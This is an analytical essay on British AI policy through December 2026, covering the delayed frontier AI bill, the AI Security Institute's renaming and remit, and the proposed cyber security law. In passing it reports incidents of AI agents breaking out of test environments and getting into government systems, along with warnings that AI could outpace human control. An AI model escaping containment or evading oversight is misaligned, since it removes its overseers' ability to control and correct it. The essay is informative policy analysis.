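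This is worrying evidence for young people looking for office work, but it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 4.5% of British jobs. The figure applies to the most exposed firms, and people who lost or never got a job there may have found one elsewhere. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could explain part of the fall in advertisements for programmers. But the data stop in 2025, and AI agents can now do much longer tasks. Carsten Jung, of the think tank IPPR, told Vickers that agents had brought forward the changes he expected. IPPR had estimated in 2024 that AI could already displace about 11% of the tasks in British jobs, rising to 59% once companies built it deeply into their systems.

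Forecasts of eventual job losses vary widely. In the scenario the Tony Blair Institute thought most likely, nearly 1.5 million workers would lose their jobs, but gradually, with losses peaking at about 100,000 a year around 2040. Its worst case was three million. Both figures depend heavily on how fast new kinds of work appear, which nobody knows yet.

The government had little to say about AI's effect on jobs when Starmer told people to push past the question. Later that year an employment minister said the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of that effect, though a Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned research they did not intend to publish. Ministers set up a unit on the future of work in January 2026. In October Healey gave £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and said he shared working people's concerns.

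## The delayed AI bill and the renamed safety institute

Before Labour courted AI companies as investors, it promised to regulate them. In opposition, Kyle said a Labour government would make developers of frontier AI report any plan to train a model above a certain level of capability, according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*. Developers would also have to test their models for safety under independent oversight and meet tough information security standards. The 2024 manifesto was less specific, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which a supporter of the bill later quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*.

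### How the bill slipped

The government weakened the promise almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws for the coming session, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. That November Kyle said he would legislate within a year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and give the institute more independence from his department.

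In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. They wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June Kyle decided to wait until the next parliamentary session and introduce a larger bill that would also cover copyright.

Starmer's public reason for waiting was that Britain should test and understand AI before regulating it. This makes sense for detailed rules on how people use AI, which could easily go out of date, but it is a poor reason to delay a duty to submit models for testing, because testing is how the government would come to understand them. Adding copyright to the bill made things worse by tying a narrow law for a few developers to a bitter dispute between the technology and creative industries.

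Hinsliff's 2024 claim that fear of falling behind makes politicians wary of challenging the industry is directly relevant to the bill's delay, though no column by her on the bill or the renaming has been found.

In December 2025 there was still no bill, and the supporter writing in LabourList blamed "competing priorities". The writer mainly argued that the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence (AI smarter than people) without knowing how to control it. OpenAI itself treats the risks of such systems as "potentially catastrophic". The writer wanted a bill that would outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence, have the AI Security Institute enforce the ban, and leave more specialised AI alone.

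That goes well beyond the manifesto, and a British ban would not cover most of the companies concerned, because they train their models abroad. The writer acknowledged this by also calling for an international ban. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI, but it asked only for the binding regulation Labour had promised, so most of them may have wanted nothing stronger than Kyle's original proposals.

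### The Paris declaration

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States refused. British officials said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions" about the country's safety, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

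Britain's stated objection was that the declaration was too weak. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had nearly the opposite worry and warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain therefore had a respectable reason to refuse, and refusing made little practical difference because the declaration wasn't binding. But the government was delaying its own AI bill at the time, and it could have shown that it wanted firmer rules by passing some. Relations with Washington probably played a part in the refusal.

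### From safety to security

Three days after the summit ended, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI.

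The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias means that a system treats some groups unfairly, for example when it screens job applicants or flags benefit claims for fraud. When Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, including "social harms like bias and misinformation".

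Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave a fuller defence in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. He had told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from. He also noted a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

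Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" to see bias cut from the renamed safety institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms, and warned that scandals over biased systems could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield, of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared ministers would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet companies.

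Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, had a different objection. She welcomed the prospect of the institute examining AI used in defence, since attackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and extract sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial checks would lead to these systems being passed as safe too early, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. Her concern had some basis, because on the day of the renaming Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and research. The Sovereign AI unit negotiated the agreement, not the institute, but the same department was now testing the company's models and seeking its help with growth.

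### Did the work change?

Kyle was right about the most dangerous capabilities. The institute kept testing new models, and its work on AI escaping human control became more prominent. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. They were then evaluating the risks of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and how well its safeguards worked.

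The institute's directors sent Burnham a letter in late November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day, and the committee member who questioned him published the exchange (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. The letter is strong evidence that the institute had not given up safety for policing and defence.

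The renaming changed the institute's responsibilities more than most of its scientists' daily work. It removed bias from the remit, but neither Kyle's letter nor the critics quoted in The Independent named a bias project that had to stop, so the institute may have lost little actual research. The change in remit still mattered, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who build remedies, which is not the same as having government scientists with early access to a new model check whether it discriminates. Such checks were also more useful now that the government was urging schools, hospitals and councils to use more AI.

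### British AI law in December 2026

Britain still has no law made for frontier AI. Existing laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply to AI as they do to other technology, but none gives the government a right to test a new model before release. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed the gap in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne.

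The committee praised the institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily and don't have to show it a model before release, report incidents or act when its scientists disagree with their own about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in all, including that the government has no power to stop a release and that nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable. Whistleblowers have too little protection. So does the public when a company publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because the company can't take them back. The MPs recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, among other measures. They argued that people will use AI widely only if they trust it, which makes regulation part of the case for growth.

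The closest thing to an AI law now before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and further regulations to follow.

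Smith reads the bill much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). She argues that if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then inspect it, demand tests and impose sanctions wherever it is based. She objects that the government introduced such large powers late, with little time for scrutiny. Her complaint about procedure is fair, though much will depend on the later regulations. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and six days later Burnham was still promising to pass it.

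Even on Smith's reading, the bill would only partly replace the one Labour promised. Its powers would depend on who uses a model, whereas the manifesto pledge depended on how powerful the model is. A company could train a very dangerous system and use it internally for months before any British power station or hospital bought access to it. The committee listed weak controls on training and internal use among the ten gaps it identified.

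Internal use is also Burnham's main worry now. On 30 November he told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails he proposed. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20 countries to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but no AI bill.

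Andrew Orlowski, in spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), dismisses all this as panic about a technology that doesn't exist. He compares it to climate politics, where he thinks talk of emergency has crowded out scrutiny. His warning about scrutiny has some merit, as the late amendment to the cyber bill shows. But the committee was responding partly to incidents that had already happened, including AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

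Burnham's ministers have since said they want an international agreement before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, in an interview covered by Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. His main fear was that Britain would lose access to the best models. Officials have a related worry that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

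The danger is real, but some evidence suggests that Reynolds exaggerates it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a law covering general-purpose models and Britain doesn't, so the gap of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how much regulation reduces access. Regulation might reduce access more in Britain, because it is a smaller market and easier for a company to skip.

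The present arrangement is also insecure. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models. Byrne raised another weakness with Burnham, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed and were becoming worried about how fast AI was advancing. If so, the companies might accept a modest British law on testing and reporting.

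Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament could use that power to require companies to show the institute a model before selling it here, which would be close to what Kyle proposed in opposition.
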